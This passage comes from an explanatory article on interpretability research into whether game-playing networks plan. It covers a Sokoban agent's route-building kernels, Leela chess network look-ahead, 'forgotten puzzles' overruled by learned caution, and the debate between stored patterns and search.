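1. **Starting the routes.** Some kernels respond to the box and the target on the board, and they place strong values in the path channels on and around them. Both routes are visible during the computation for the first move, and "down" and "right" have similar values on the box's square.
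2. **Extending them.** If a square has a strong value in the "right" channel, a forward kernel strengthens the next square to the right, which is where the push would take the box. A backward kernel does the reverse and extends a route from the target towards the box. Other kernels let a route turn by passing its value from one direction's channel to another's. These are weaker, so a route usually continues straight on until something blocks it.
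3. **Stopping them.** The kernels would otherwise carry a route past the target or into a wall. Signals from targets, boxes and walls add negative values at those squares, which cancel the extension.
4. **Choosing one.** Where two directions compete for the same square, each one reduces the other. "Down" has a slight advantage in the weights, so it suppresses "right" on the box's square during the computation for the second move. The extension kernels then strengthen the rest of the chosen route.

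A simplified calculation shows how quickly a small advantage can decide the last step. Suppose "down" starts at 0.55 and "right" at 0.50, and at each update each direction gains half of its own value and loses half of its rival's. Their total stays at 1.05, but the gap between them doubles each time, growing from 0.05 to 0.80 after four updates. "Down" is then at about 0.93 and "right" at about 0.13. The real network uses different weights and limits how large the values can get, but the principle is the same. When the researchers set the kernels connecting the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

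The negative values also let the network abandon a route it has already built. On a larger level, the route growing back from the target went straight through a junction, then turned and ran into a wall. The wall produced a strong negative value, which the extension kernels carried back along the route just as they carry positive values. This weakened the route at the junction, and the network extended the alternative until it connected with the route growing from the box.

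Taufeeque and colleagues checked this explanation by making the negative values at the wall positive. The network then planned to push the box straight through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels at moments when part of a plan was fading next to a negative value. Reversing the negative value stopped the fading 85.1% of the time in channels for pushes more than about ten steps away, and 48.9% of the time in those for nearer pushes. The lower figure may be partly because the near-term channels also use negative values to choose between directions.

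The kernels therefore contain part of a model of the game, even though the training was model-free. They encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it and which squares it can't enter.

### Whether the network compares plans

The level with two equal routes seems to show a simple form of search, because the network develops both routes and keeps one. Whether it evaluates the routes by where they lead is less clear. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. They couldn't find a value attached to each plan. They also compared the network with a standard search program and found that levels requiring more search from the program did not clearly require more thinking time from the network.

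Their later study suggests that the network chooses whichever route it finishes connecting first. This is usually the shorter one, because the kernels extend each route by only a few squares at a time. To separate a route's length from how soon it connects, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They then edited the network's memory so that each route was missing only two squares. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter one.

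The network therefore doesn't seem to compute a total score for each route and compare the totals. Its values distinguish routes that can work from routes that hit a wall, and they determine which route the network keeps, so the researchers compare them to an internal value function and describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer. Under the definition of search used for chess, the DRC generates alternatives and chooses among them, but it evaluates them quite crudely. It mostly checks whether a route connects, and it chooses between routes square by square instead of comparing complete plans. The evidence for planning is stronger than the evidence for search, since planning doesn't require comparing several complete plans.

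### Testing the explanation

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should hurt performance more than erasing that of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by setting each channel's stored value to zero, which removed what it had carried over from earlier but let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The difference isn't just due to the number of channels, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a 41.3% drop.

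They also edited the channels to change the agent's next action. The scores below show how often this worked, alongside the probe results from the 2024 study.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent route channels together | 88.1% |
| Box route channels | 86.3% |
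| Agent route channels | 53.2% |
| Box plan, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Agent plan, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are less impressive than they look because those channels feed almost directly into the agent's choice of move. The box-route result is more important because those channels represent pushes that may be many steps away. That result is only slightly better than the probe's, so the channels are useful mainly because they let researchers study the weights that build the plan.

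The researchers examined four more networks, trained from different random starting points, to check whether their findings were peculiar to the original. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original. All four had similar extension kernels, and the suppression between directions was also generally present. The DRC therefore probably learns the same method regularly. However, the researchers compared only the networks' structure, and they ran the most detailed experiments only on the original.

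The most demanding test used the explanation to repair a failure. The DRC was trained on 10-by-10 boards, counting the outer walls, and it often fails on much larger ones. Taufeeque and colleagues saw that the values along a route fade as it gets longer, so that on a 40-by-40 board the plan disappears after 10 to 15 squares. If the extension kernels build the route, strengthening them should make the plan reach further. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the memory by a constant, the network solved the 40-by-40 level.

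The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but the appendix that describes the experiment reports that 1.2 solved the level and 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop, so 1.2 is probably correct. The same factor of 1.2 also let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, up from 15 by 15. Strengthening all of the network's weights didn't work as well, which supports the idea that these particular weights limit how far it can plan. However, the adjustment is delicate and was tested on a few specially designed levels.

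### How far the findings extend

Sokoban suits this network unusually well. Each channel is a grid of the same shape as the board, and a kernel passes information to neighbouring squares, much as a push moves a box by one square. Boxes and targets also provide obvious places to start a route from each end. A method like this could be much harder to learn for a task without a fixed layout or a visible goal, and if a network did learn one, researchers might not be able to read the plan so easily.

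The explanation of the DRC itself is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels, although these seem to matter little for performance. They also can't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can change which plan it chooses, for no apparent reason.

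In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a smaller DRC, with one layer and one tick, also pauses and improves its plans, but is worse at planning far ahead. They also studied a ResNet, which, like Leela, has no memory between moves. A probe predicted the ResNet's future box pushes with an F1 of 84.5%, about as well as it did the DRC's. The plan improved from layer to layer within a single forward pass, mostly in the first four of the network's nine blocks. But the ResNet can't use extra thinking time, and it solved only 59% of medium levels, compared with 77% for the DRC. These results make it more plausible that a chess network could form a plan in one pass, although researchers have explained only how the DRC builds its plans, not how the ResNet does.

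Evidence from other games is even weaker. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a DRC trained on Mini PacMan, a simplified version of the arcade game also played on a grid, but their probing results are preliminary. They consider it an open question whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

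## The view that both operate and recognition can overrule the plan

The findings so far are consistent with one network using both recognition and look-ahead, in proportions that vary from position to position. The two might then lead to different moves, and something has to settle which one the network plays. Researchers have found thousands of puzzles in which Leela seems to compute the right move and then plays another.

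### Between a look-up table and brute force

Jenner describes a scale that runs from a look-up table, which stores a move for every position and calculates nothing, to a brute-force tree search, which goes through every continuation and uses no rules of thumb. Jenner thinks Leela is far from both ends but finds it hard to place more exactly. Neither end is realistic for a network of this size, because its 109 million parameters can't hold a separate answer for every chess position, and a single pass could hardly work through the 50 million or so lines that are five moves long. Human masters also fall in between, since they combine stored templates with calculation.

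Jenner expects that most of Leela's parameters store knowledge and patterns, and finds it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of its strength. You can therefore accept the evidence for look-ahead and still think that Leela's strength comes mostly from recognition.

It is less clear whether Leela switches look-ahead on and off. Jenner's guess, given to Filan, is that it always runs, because neural networks probably can't easily shut down part of their computation for particular inputs. The parts of the network involved do change with the position. The head L12H12 matters most in sacrifices like the knight move to g6, but Cruz found that two other heads matter more when all three moves land on the same square.

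*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from an AI alignment research programme, compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move. The grandmaster has no time for a tree search and relies on rules of thumb shaped by years of slower calculation. The post predicts something similar in networks, a "messy stack of heuristics combined with search-like abilities". The main reason it gives is that a search repeats the same step many times, and a network without loops would need a new copy of that step in each layer, taking up space that would be better used for rules of thumb.

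The comparison probably understates what Leela does. By Gobet's estimate of how fast people can calculate, a grandmaster with one second plays almost purely by recognition. But Leela's choice can depend on a move it would make two of its own turns later, and perhaps slightly on one three turns later. The post's argument also applies mainly to networks without loops, a limit stated in the post. The Sokoban agent has a loop and builds its plans by applying the same kernels repeatedly.

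### Reading a move from every layer

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* investigates which move a Leela chess network favours at each stage of its computation, which helps show how recognition and look-ahead interact. Jenner and colleagues tested the same network for look-ahead. The study first appeared as *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), and its latest version dates from autumn 2026.

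The study uses the logit lens, a method that converts a network's intermediate activations into an output. A logit is the raw score a network gives an option before turning the scores into probabilities. Each of Leela's layers has an attention step, which moves information between squares, and a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. Both steps add their results to the activations. After the last layer, the policy head turns the activations into move probabilities.

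The layers are numbered from 0 to 14. To read the network's preference after layer 9, Sandmann and colleagues set the results of both steps to zero in layers 10 to 14. They keep the rescaling that each layer applies, because the policy head works with rescaled activations. The method involves no extra training, which is an advantage here because a decoder trained to predict the final output would tend to hide any disagreement between the layers.

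They then had the layers play each other at chess, with 400 games for every pair.

| Where they read the move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (the network's actual output) | 2,268 |

Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, hardly changes until layer 10 and then rises steeply. This improvement is good evidence that the lens picks up real preferences, but training never required the earlier layers to produce a playable move. A reading from layer 9 shows what the policy head would output given the activations at that point, which isn't quite the same as a decision by the network.

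Leela's ranking of the moves in its middle layers has almost nothing in common with its final ranking, so it isn't simply becoming surer of an early favourite. In one puzzle, Black can sacrifice a knight and then give checkmate with a rook. The network favours queen moves before the first layer and captures in the early layers. Layer 9 gives 49% to a queen check that loses, and layer 12 gives 52% to a quiet rook move. The final output gives 88% to the correct move, the knight sacrifice.

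### Forgotten puzzles

Sometimes the order is reversed, and an earlier layer favours the correct move but the output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. In one of them, Black can give up the queen on f1 and checkmate on the next move. The sacrifice has a probability of 88.3% at layer 12, 30.6% at layer 13 and 5.8% in the output. Leela's top move is instead to retreat the queen to c8, which leaves Black losing.

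The researchers collected such cases from about 900,000 Lichess puzzles. As in the original look-ahead study, they removed easy puzzles by keeping only those where a much weaker network gave the correct first move a probability below 5%. The correct move also had to be Leela's top choice at some earlier layer but not in the output. Leela also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the game reached that move, which suggests that it can handle the rest of the line. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. A matching search for puzzles that Leela solves found 23,601, so forgetting is common among hard puzzles of this kind. The same gap between earlier layers and the output appears in four other Leela networks.

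The correct move could sometimes rank first by chance in one of the many layers, so the researchers repeated the original look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Leela still assigns the correct move some probability in these positions, so they could measure whether disturbing the look-ahead lowers it.

- **Patching.** The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test, patching it reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 95% of patches to random squares did.
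- **The attention weight in L12H12.** Removing the single weight that links the third move's square to the first cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, as it did in solved ones. In the queen puzzle, the sacrifice fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.
- **Probing.** A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the positions themselves.

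Look-ahead is therefore still running in most forgotten puzzles. But it may not be why an earlier layer favoured the correct move, since recognition could have suggested the same move. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. After they removed the one weight in L12H12, the move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 5.8% when they removed the strongest other weight in the same head. A similar weight in another head partly acts as a backup, and removing both raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the equivalent control.

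These figures are minimums because the information could reach the first move by other routes. Still, in more than half of these puzzles, nobody has shown that the earlier layers needed look-ahead to find the move, so some forgotten puzzles may be cases where one learned preference overrules another.

### What replaces the solution

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step. It therefore loses its lead in the feed-forward step that follows, which is the network's final computation before the policy head.

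Among the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and more than three quarters start with a check. In 68.3% of the puzzles, Leela plays a quiet move instead. The 87.3% figure is somewhat inflated because the weak-network filter favours sacrifices. In a fairer comparison of 10,000 puzzles without that filter, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

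Part of Leela's network favours the winning move in forgotten puzzles, but its value estimate doesn't reflect the win until the move is on the board, so it goes too far to say that the network as a whole has found the win and discarded it. The estimate gives the player an average winning chance of 63.0% in solved puzzles but only 21.6% in forgotten ones. When the researchers play the correct move and run the network again, the average for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. In the queen puzzle, the estimate rises from 1.4% to 99.8%.

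### Steering against caution

The pattern suggests that Leela has a learned preference for safe play, which the last layers apply even when the risky move wins. Sandmann and colleagues measured this preference with scores from Stockfish 8, the engine whose concepts McGrath and colleagues had used for their probes. For a concept c, such as the safety of the player's own king, the preference at layer ℓ is

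Δc_ℓ = sum over all legal moves m of p_ℓ(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where p_ℓ(m) is the probability that the logit lens reads for the move. Suppose one move raises king safety by 10 points and another lowers it by 30. A layer that gives them 80% and 20% has a preference of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2. If a later layer gives them 95% and 5%, the preference rises to 8.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers tended to favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

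This shift could be a side effect of better play, so the researchers used steering to test whether it causes the forgetting. They changed the activations h on every square at one layer to

h′ = h + α × n × v

Here v is the unit vector along which a small change to the activations most increases the final output's preference for a concept, averaged over ordinary game positions. The average size of the activations at that layer is n, and α sets the strength of the intervention. A negative α reduces the network's preference for the concept.

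The best setting made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats at layer 13. Its α of −0.5 is a strong push, half the size of the activations themselves. This setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose it. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, they chose the strength on one half and tested it on the other, and the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random directions did much worse. Over the whole set, steering gained 519 puzzles but lost 129 that Leela had previously solved.

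This result may not show that the network had already found the solutions, because puzzles tend to reward bold moves and making any network play more boldly might raise its score. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering evidently does more than recover lost solutions. A higher puzzle score needn't mean better chess, as Miłosz and colleagues found with their puzzle-trained network.

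Two further checks partly answer the objection. Concepts closely tied to captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves tended to work better for steering, but the link was only moderate. Three of the four safety concepts recovered more puzzles than this link would predict, and the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, recovered only slightly more.

The second check is more convincing. The researchers took 240 forgotten puzzles that steering at layer 2 recovered and tracked the correct move's probability through the later layers. It stayed close to normal through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the last layer. If steering had mainly helped the network find new solutions, you would expect the gain to appear earlier. Steering seems instead to weaken the final step that normally lowers the correct move's probability.

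### Whether training asked for the wrong move

Leela is trained to match the visit shares of a search, not to solve puzzles. If that search spent most of its visits on the quiet move, Leela would only be doing what it had learned to do. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on every puzzle and compared its visit shares with the network's probabilities using cross-entropy, where lower is better.

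| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Search's share of visits on the correct move (mean) | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Probability of the correct move at layer 13 (median) | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Probability of the correct move in the output (median) | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Mismatch with the search at layer 13 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Mismatch with the search in the output | 2.22 | 0.52 |

The training target would have put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the objective isn't at fault. In 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela would have had a lower loss if it had stopped at layer 13.

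The two columns differ partly because the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the output was right. But the last layer added about 600 Elo points in the tournament, so it is very useful overall. Training reduces the average loss over all positions, so a cautious tendency can survive if it helps in most games and hurts only in rare ones. The researchers think positions like the forgotten puzzles probably never came up in training. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it by changing the training data.

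In normal use, Leela's hand-written search corrects most of these mistakes, but the network lacks this correction when used without a search. The full engine finds the correct move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles after evaluating up to eight positions, and in 99.1% after evaluating up to 2,048. Using move probabilities from layer 13 instead of the output raises the eight-position figure to 75.3%. The override therefore makes the search evaluate more positions, but rarely prevents it from eventually finding the correct move.

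### What finding an algorithm establishes

The experiments on what causes the forgetting used only one network. The concepts are also human-made stand-ins. Stockfish's scores describe the position after a single move, and Leela may represent safety quite differently. The researchers also have not traced how the last feed-forward step produces its preference, so "caution" reasonably describes what steering reduces but is not an identified mechanism. The last layer might be reacting to a threat that the network has calculated.

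Even with these limits, the forgotten puzzles show that an algorithm found inside a network does not necessarily determine its output. Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, where the look-ahead and the chosen move agree. Someone who relied on those results and read layer 12 in the queen puzzle would confidently predict the sacrifice, but Leela would play something else. It would also be a mistake to conclude from a wrong move that the network was unable to find the right one.

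A plan can have much more control in other networks. The Sokoban agent, for example, usually follows its planned box routes even after researchers edit those routes. Researchers who find a plan in a network therefore still have to measure how much it influences the network's actions, and they have to do so in situations where the network's other preferences conflict with the plan.

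## Stored patterns or computed moves: how to tell them apart

The results for Leela have an explanation that doesn't involve look-ahead. Training may have taught the network patterns that span several moves, and such patterns also depend on the squares where pieces will land later. The LessWrong forum user p.b. raised this objection in *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, a discussion with Jenner.

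In the puzzle, White moves a knight to g6 and then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. On p.b.'s account, the network first learns that the knight move is often good when the black king is on h8, the king can't escape to g8 and a rook or queen can reach the edge of the board. At this stage the network sometimes plays the move in positions where it fails, and further training adds exceptions. For example, the move fails if a black bishop on d2 can block the check on h6, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network that has learned enough of these conditions needs information about h4 to choose its first move. Patching h4 would therefore damage its choice, even if the network never computes what happens after the knight move.

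For this reason, p.b. thinks the methods Jenner and colleagues used can't separate the two cases even in principle. Any network that plays these positions well must have the relevant information somewhere, and the dispute is about how it got there. Jenner replied that the same attention heads seem to handle future moves in a wide range of positions, which you might not expect from a collection of separate patterns. But p.b. accepts that the network has general-purpose parts, such as ones that compute which squares a bishop can reach, and many different patterns could use the same parts.

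### What a procedure would do differently

According to p.b., a procedure differs from a stored pattern in that it works on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the training data never included a piece blocking the rook's check on h4. A network that relies on patterns might still compute that the bishop on d2 can reach h6, but nothing it learned would link this to the knight move. A network that looks ahead would follow the line to the rook's check, find the block and reject the knight move.

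Jenner answered that generalisation comes in degrees. A network that has seen a bishop block a rook's checkmate on h4 might recognise the same block only on that square, or also with the rook on h3, or anywhere on the board, or when a bishop gives the checkmate. It might even apply the idea to a rook that traps a queen. Jenner sees no clear point on this scale where patterns end and look-ahead begins. For p.b., everything on the scale is pattern recognition, whereas look-ahead would let a player be almost certain about a checkmate unlike any it had seen before.

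In a later exchange, p.b. proposed a second difference, that a procedure needs less stored knowledge. A network that recognises patterns improves by storing more of them, so p.b. argued that if it were turning into one that searches, it should reach a turning point where it starts replacing patterns with a general method. Something like this happens in "grokking", where a network trained on a toy task first memorises its examples and much later learns the underlying rule. But p.b. doubts that Leela has reached such a point. Jenner would also place Leela on the pattern side, but doesn't see why there should be a turning point, because a network starts storing less as soon as it moves away from a complete look-up table. They ended up disagreeing more about the concepts than about Leela, and Jenner knew of no experiment where their predictions would clearly differ.

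How much knowledge a network has stored seems a poor test of whether it searches, because a network that learned to search would still benefit from its stored patterns and might never discard them. Performance on unfamiliar inputs is easier to measure, and most of the tests below try to measure it.

### A test with composed chess problems

To test Leela, p.b. used composed chess problems, which tend to look unlike game positions and to have surprising solutions. The initial 193,704 problems came from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Removing those with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish left 54,424. In many of these, White is winning easily and the difficulty is finding the fastest checkmate, which Leela never learned to do. The final set therefore contained only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, 1,274 of them checkmates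 in fewer than ten moves.

Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the problems, and did so more often when the checkmate was longer. p.b. expected the opposite if Leela was calculating, because longer checkmates are harder for people and for engines that search.

The second prediction was that a player who finds a forced checkmate should become sure of winning, even when far behind in material. Leela's value estimate gave White about a 40% chance of winning when it chose the right first move, regardless of the length of the solution, and about 30% when it chose a wrong one. In problems that it solved with White far behind in material, the average estimate fell to zero. From these results, p.b. concluded that calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's strength, but allowed that look-ahead might occasionally help.

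The result on length is weaker than it looks, because short problems may have stranger first moves. As p.b. points out, the composer of a short problem has to put the surprise into the first move, while a longer problem has room for it later. Lin and colleagues found the opposite trend when they tested a newer Leela network, without search, on checkmate puzzles of different lengths from ordinary Lichess games.

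| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |

Miłosz and colleagues found a similar decline in another network. Whether longer checkmates are harder for these networks seems to depend on where the puzzles come from, so length alone is weak evidence of how the networks solve the puzzles.

Jenner's main objection was that many of Leela's correct first moves were probably lucky. The problems may be far too hard for Leela, and it may sometimes pick the right move just because that move looks natural. Its value estimate would then stay low whether or not it can look ahead in easier positions. Jenner's team had filtered its own puzzles with a weaker network to avoid such lucky moves. The critic had considered a similar filter, but expected people to object that it deliberately selected puzzles that are hard for networks.

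Sandmann and colleagues' data partly support Jenner. In their filtered Lichess puzzles, the gap between Leela's average estimates for solved and forgotten puzzles was about four times the gap p.b. found. In the forgotten puzzles, the estimate could also stay low even when an earlier layer strongly favoured the winning move.

However, one result in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* favours the stored-patterns explanation. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value estimate is higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. Comparing the two estimates would therefore almost always identify the right move, so in these positions the network doesn't make effective use of even a one-move comparison. Leela fails in all of these cases, so they don't show how often it makes such comparisons successfully.

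### Shuffled pieces and other unfamiliar boards

Chess960 shuffles the starting position, which makes memorised openings useless. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used the variant to test Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter network. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions with six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre. The researchers trained probes for these concepts on standard positions and tested them on the Chess960 ones.

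Accuracy fell for every concept and every type of probe. The best probe's accuracy dropped from 83.6% to 72.4% for a knight outpost (a secure advanced square for a knight) and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. The paper's summary gives the fall as 10–20%, but the detailed results range from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts.

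That conclusion is stronger than the results justify. The new positions came from different games, and a probe can fail to transfer for reasons largely unrelated to memorisation. More importantly, a network that searched would need these concepts too, and it might apply them less well on unusual boards. The paper also states that the network's rating falls from 2,750 to near amateur level in Chess960, but it doesn't report a test of this.

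In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) did measure playing strength. They trained their own network of the same size on moves chosen by Stockfish and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of that engine. It came third of six in standard chess, 88 rating points above the tournament average, and fifth in Chess960, 110 points below average. Against people and programs on Lichess, however, its ratings were about the same in both games, at 1,550 in standard chess and 1,571 in Chess960.

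Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this contrast comes from a difference between the opponents. Stockfish searches in the same way wherever the pieces start, while people also lose their memorised openings and familiar patterns. If so, the network loses about as much strength as a typical human player when the starting position changes. That is evidence that it depends on familiar positions, but it doesn't rule out calculation, since people do both.

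The same study includes a more controlled test. Before training, the researchers removed from the training data every board that a player can reach only by promoting a pawn, such as one with three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. These made up about 2.5 million of the 528 million boards. They then tested the trained network on 1,000 puzzles of the removed kind and 1,000 ordinary ones.

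| | Ordinary puzzles | Puzzles with unseen sets of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| First move matches Stockfish's top choice | 70.5% | 67.7% |
| Whole solution correct | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Legal moves | 100% | 99.6% |

The small drop isn't a serious problem for p.b.'s view, because a third queen attacks along the same lines as the first, so a pattern learned with one queen could still apply. The network did much worse on extreme boards with up to 15 white knights. It still made legal moves 90.2% of the time, but agreed with Stockfish's first choice only 2.0% of the time. These boards may have many winning moves, so some of the disagreements probably weren't mistakes.

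Researchers can also place the pieces at random, as in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026). Its positions contain fewer pawns than usual because pawn structures account for most of the familiar patterns in chess. This makes the positions mostly tactical, so they test calculation and use of the rules more than long-term strategy. But a random board can still contain familiar patterns, because a knight can attack a king and queen at once wherever the other pieces stand.

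### Two rival moves and a missed checkmate

Tests on unusual boards measure only the network's output. Lin and colleagues instead traced how the newer Leela network arrives at each of its leading moves. For each move, they identified the simple features that influence it most and how those features affect each other, which together they call the move's pathway.

In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a different queen capture, so it misses the checkmate. Lin and colleagues used three interventions to investigate why.

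- White's bishop on d3 protects the queen when it lands on h7. When the researchers cut the links that carry this information, the probability of checkmate fell to 23.4%, and a stronger push against the same features took it to 0.7%.
- A black rook on f7 defends g7 but not h7. When they copied the feature for the rook's protection to h7, as if the rook did defend it, the probability fell to 9.3%.
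- White also has a pawn on g2, which makes no difference to the checkmate. Without the pawn, the probability rose to 91.7%. When they left it on the board and removed only the feature that detects it, the probability was 90.6%.

The first two results show that the network's choice depends on what makes the checkmate work. The third is hard to reconcile with a search, because a program that tried each legal move and checked for mate would find this one with or without the pawn. Lin and colleagues think the network overrates White's need to defend when the pawn is there, and so rates a cautious move more highly. This resembles the preference for safe play in the forgotten puzzles, so an early layer might have favoured the checkmate and a later one a safer move. The third result is also a single, unusual example from a network that solves 99.6% of checkmates in one.

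The pathways for rival moves share few features and have little effect on each other. When the network strongly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features on the same pathway by an average of 67.1%, but those on the rival move's pathway by only 1.8%. Either search or stored patterns could produce this separation. A hand-written search examines the continuations of each move separately and compares only the resulting values, and a network that scored each move with its own stored patterns would show much the same separation.

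### Turning up a network's skill setting

If stronger play depends on calculating further ahead, a network might need more of its layers to play at a higher level. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) tested where the computation happens as skill increases. The study used Maia-3, an eight-layer network that predicts human moves. Maia-3 takes the player's rating as an input, so Litman could change its level of play from 700 to 2,500 without changing any weights.

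At each level, Litman removed the network's 128 attention heads one at a time and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. If m_ℓ is the total change from removing the heads in layer ℓ, ignoring its sign, the average depth of the computation is

Σ (ℓ × m_ℓ) / Σ m_ℓ

Suppose layer 2 contributes 6 units and layer 6 contributes 2. The average is (12 + 12) / 8, or 3.0. If layer 6's contribution doubles, the average becomes (12 + 24) / 10, or 3.6, although layer 2's contribution is unchanged.

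Litman found something like this in the network when studying forks that attack the king and queen together. Between the lowest and highest rating settings, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It rose at each of the 18 steps in rating. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount throughout, while two heads in later layers contributed four to eight times as much at the highest rating as at the lowest.

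Litman notes that the direction of this shift matches van Opheusden and colleagues' finding that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. But using a deeper layer is not the same as calculating a longer line of play, and the other results don't suggest that the network was calculating further. Quiet moves that create no threats also shifted to deeper layers. Blunders that give away a piece shifted 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper, even though the network became less likely to play them.

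Litman then used Lichess puzzles to compare solutions of different lengths. The figures below show how much further the solution's first move shifted than the network's best alternative in the same position.

| Type of puzzle | Extra shift in layers |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | 0.51 |
| Checkmate in one | 0.15 |
| Checkmate in two | 0.10 |
| Checkmate in three | 0.12 |
| Very long solution without checkmate | 0.10 |
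| Sacrifice | 0.01 |

If the extra depth came from following longer lines, checkmates in three should have shifted more than checkmates in one, but the differences between them are within the margin of error. The largest shift was for knight forks, and one of the late heads that grew most appears to link squares a knight's move apart. This fits a network that adds more specialised recognition at higher skill settings. However, Maia-3 predicts what people of a given rating would play, so calculation may help it less than it would help a network trained to find the best move. Removing attention heads also does not test the processing that happens separately on each square.

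### Five tests compared

The table lists each view's predictions for five kinds of test. Several match the signs of search that researchers look for in human players.

| Test | If the network uses stored patterns | If it computes moves | Found in chess | Found in Sokoban | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Play gets much worse | Play holds up fairly well | Small drop on puzzles with unseen sets of pieces, larger drop in Chess960 against Stockfish | Small drop with seven boxes instead of four, frequent failure on much larger boards | Small patterns survive on strange boards, and a search also needs good evaluations |
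| More thinking time | No benefit | More benefit when the solution is further away | Not possible within one forward pass | About 5% more medium levels solved, and longer corridors need more time | Extra time may only help information spread across the board |
| Comparison of lines | Each move gets its own score | A worse outcome late in one line shifts the choice to another | Disturbing a later move in one line often favours the other, as Cruz found | Two routes develop and one suppresses the other | Separate scores give the same result when probabilities must add up to 100% |
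| Causal use of future moves | Future squares matter in familiar tactics | They also matter in new tactics | The third move's square matters in selected puzzles | Editing the planned box route usually changes the next push | A stored pattern can include future squares |
| Confidence after finding a line | Little change | A clear rise | 40% against 30% in composed problems, 63.0% against 21.6% in selected Lichess puzzles | Not measured directly | The first move may be a guess, and the value estimate can miss what other parts of the network compute |

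The Sokoban results fit computed moves better than the chess results do. The Sokoban network applies the same kernels repeatedly, which is close to what p.b. means by a procedure. The chess evidence is strongest for the causal use of future moves, but p.b.'s objection applies most directly to that test. The chess evidence also may not describe Leela's play in general, because Jenner and colleagues studied a narrow selection of puzzles, and Jenner's informal impression is that the mechanisms are much less common in randomly chosen positions.

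### Controlling what the network sees in training

All of these chess tests are limited because nobody knows exactly which patterns the network has already learned. The most informative experiment would control for this by removing a tactic from the training data and then testing the network on it. Critics and defenders of look-ahead have both discussed a version of this experiment.

In the version p.b. suggested, researchers train a network to choose the best move and to predict whether a position leads to a forced checkmate. They remove one tactic from the checkmate examples but keep it in the move examples, so the network would still learn the right moves. If it looks ahead, it could follow those moves to the end and predict the checkmate. If it relies on patterns, it would never have learned to connect this tactic with checkmate, and p.b. expects that it would rarely predict one.

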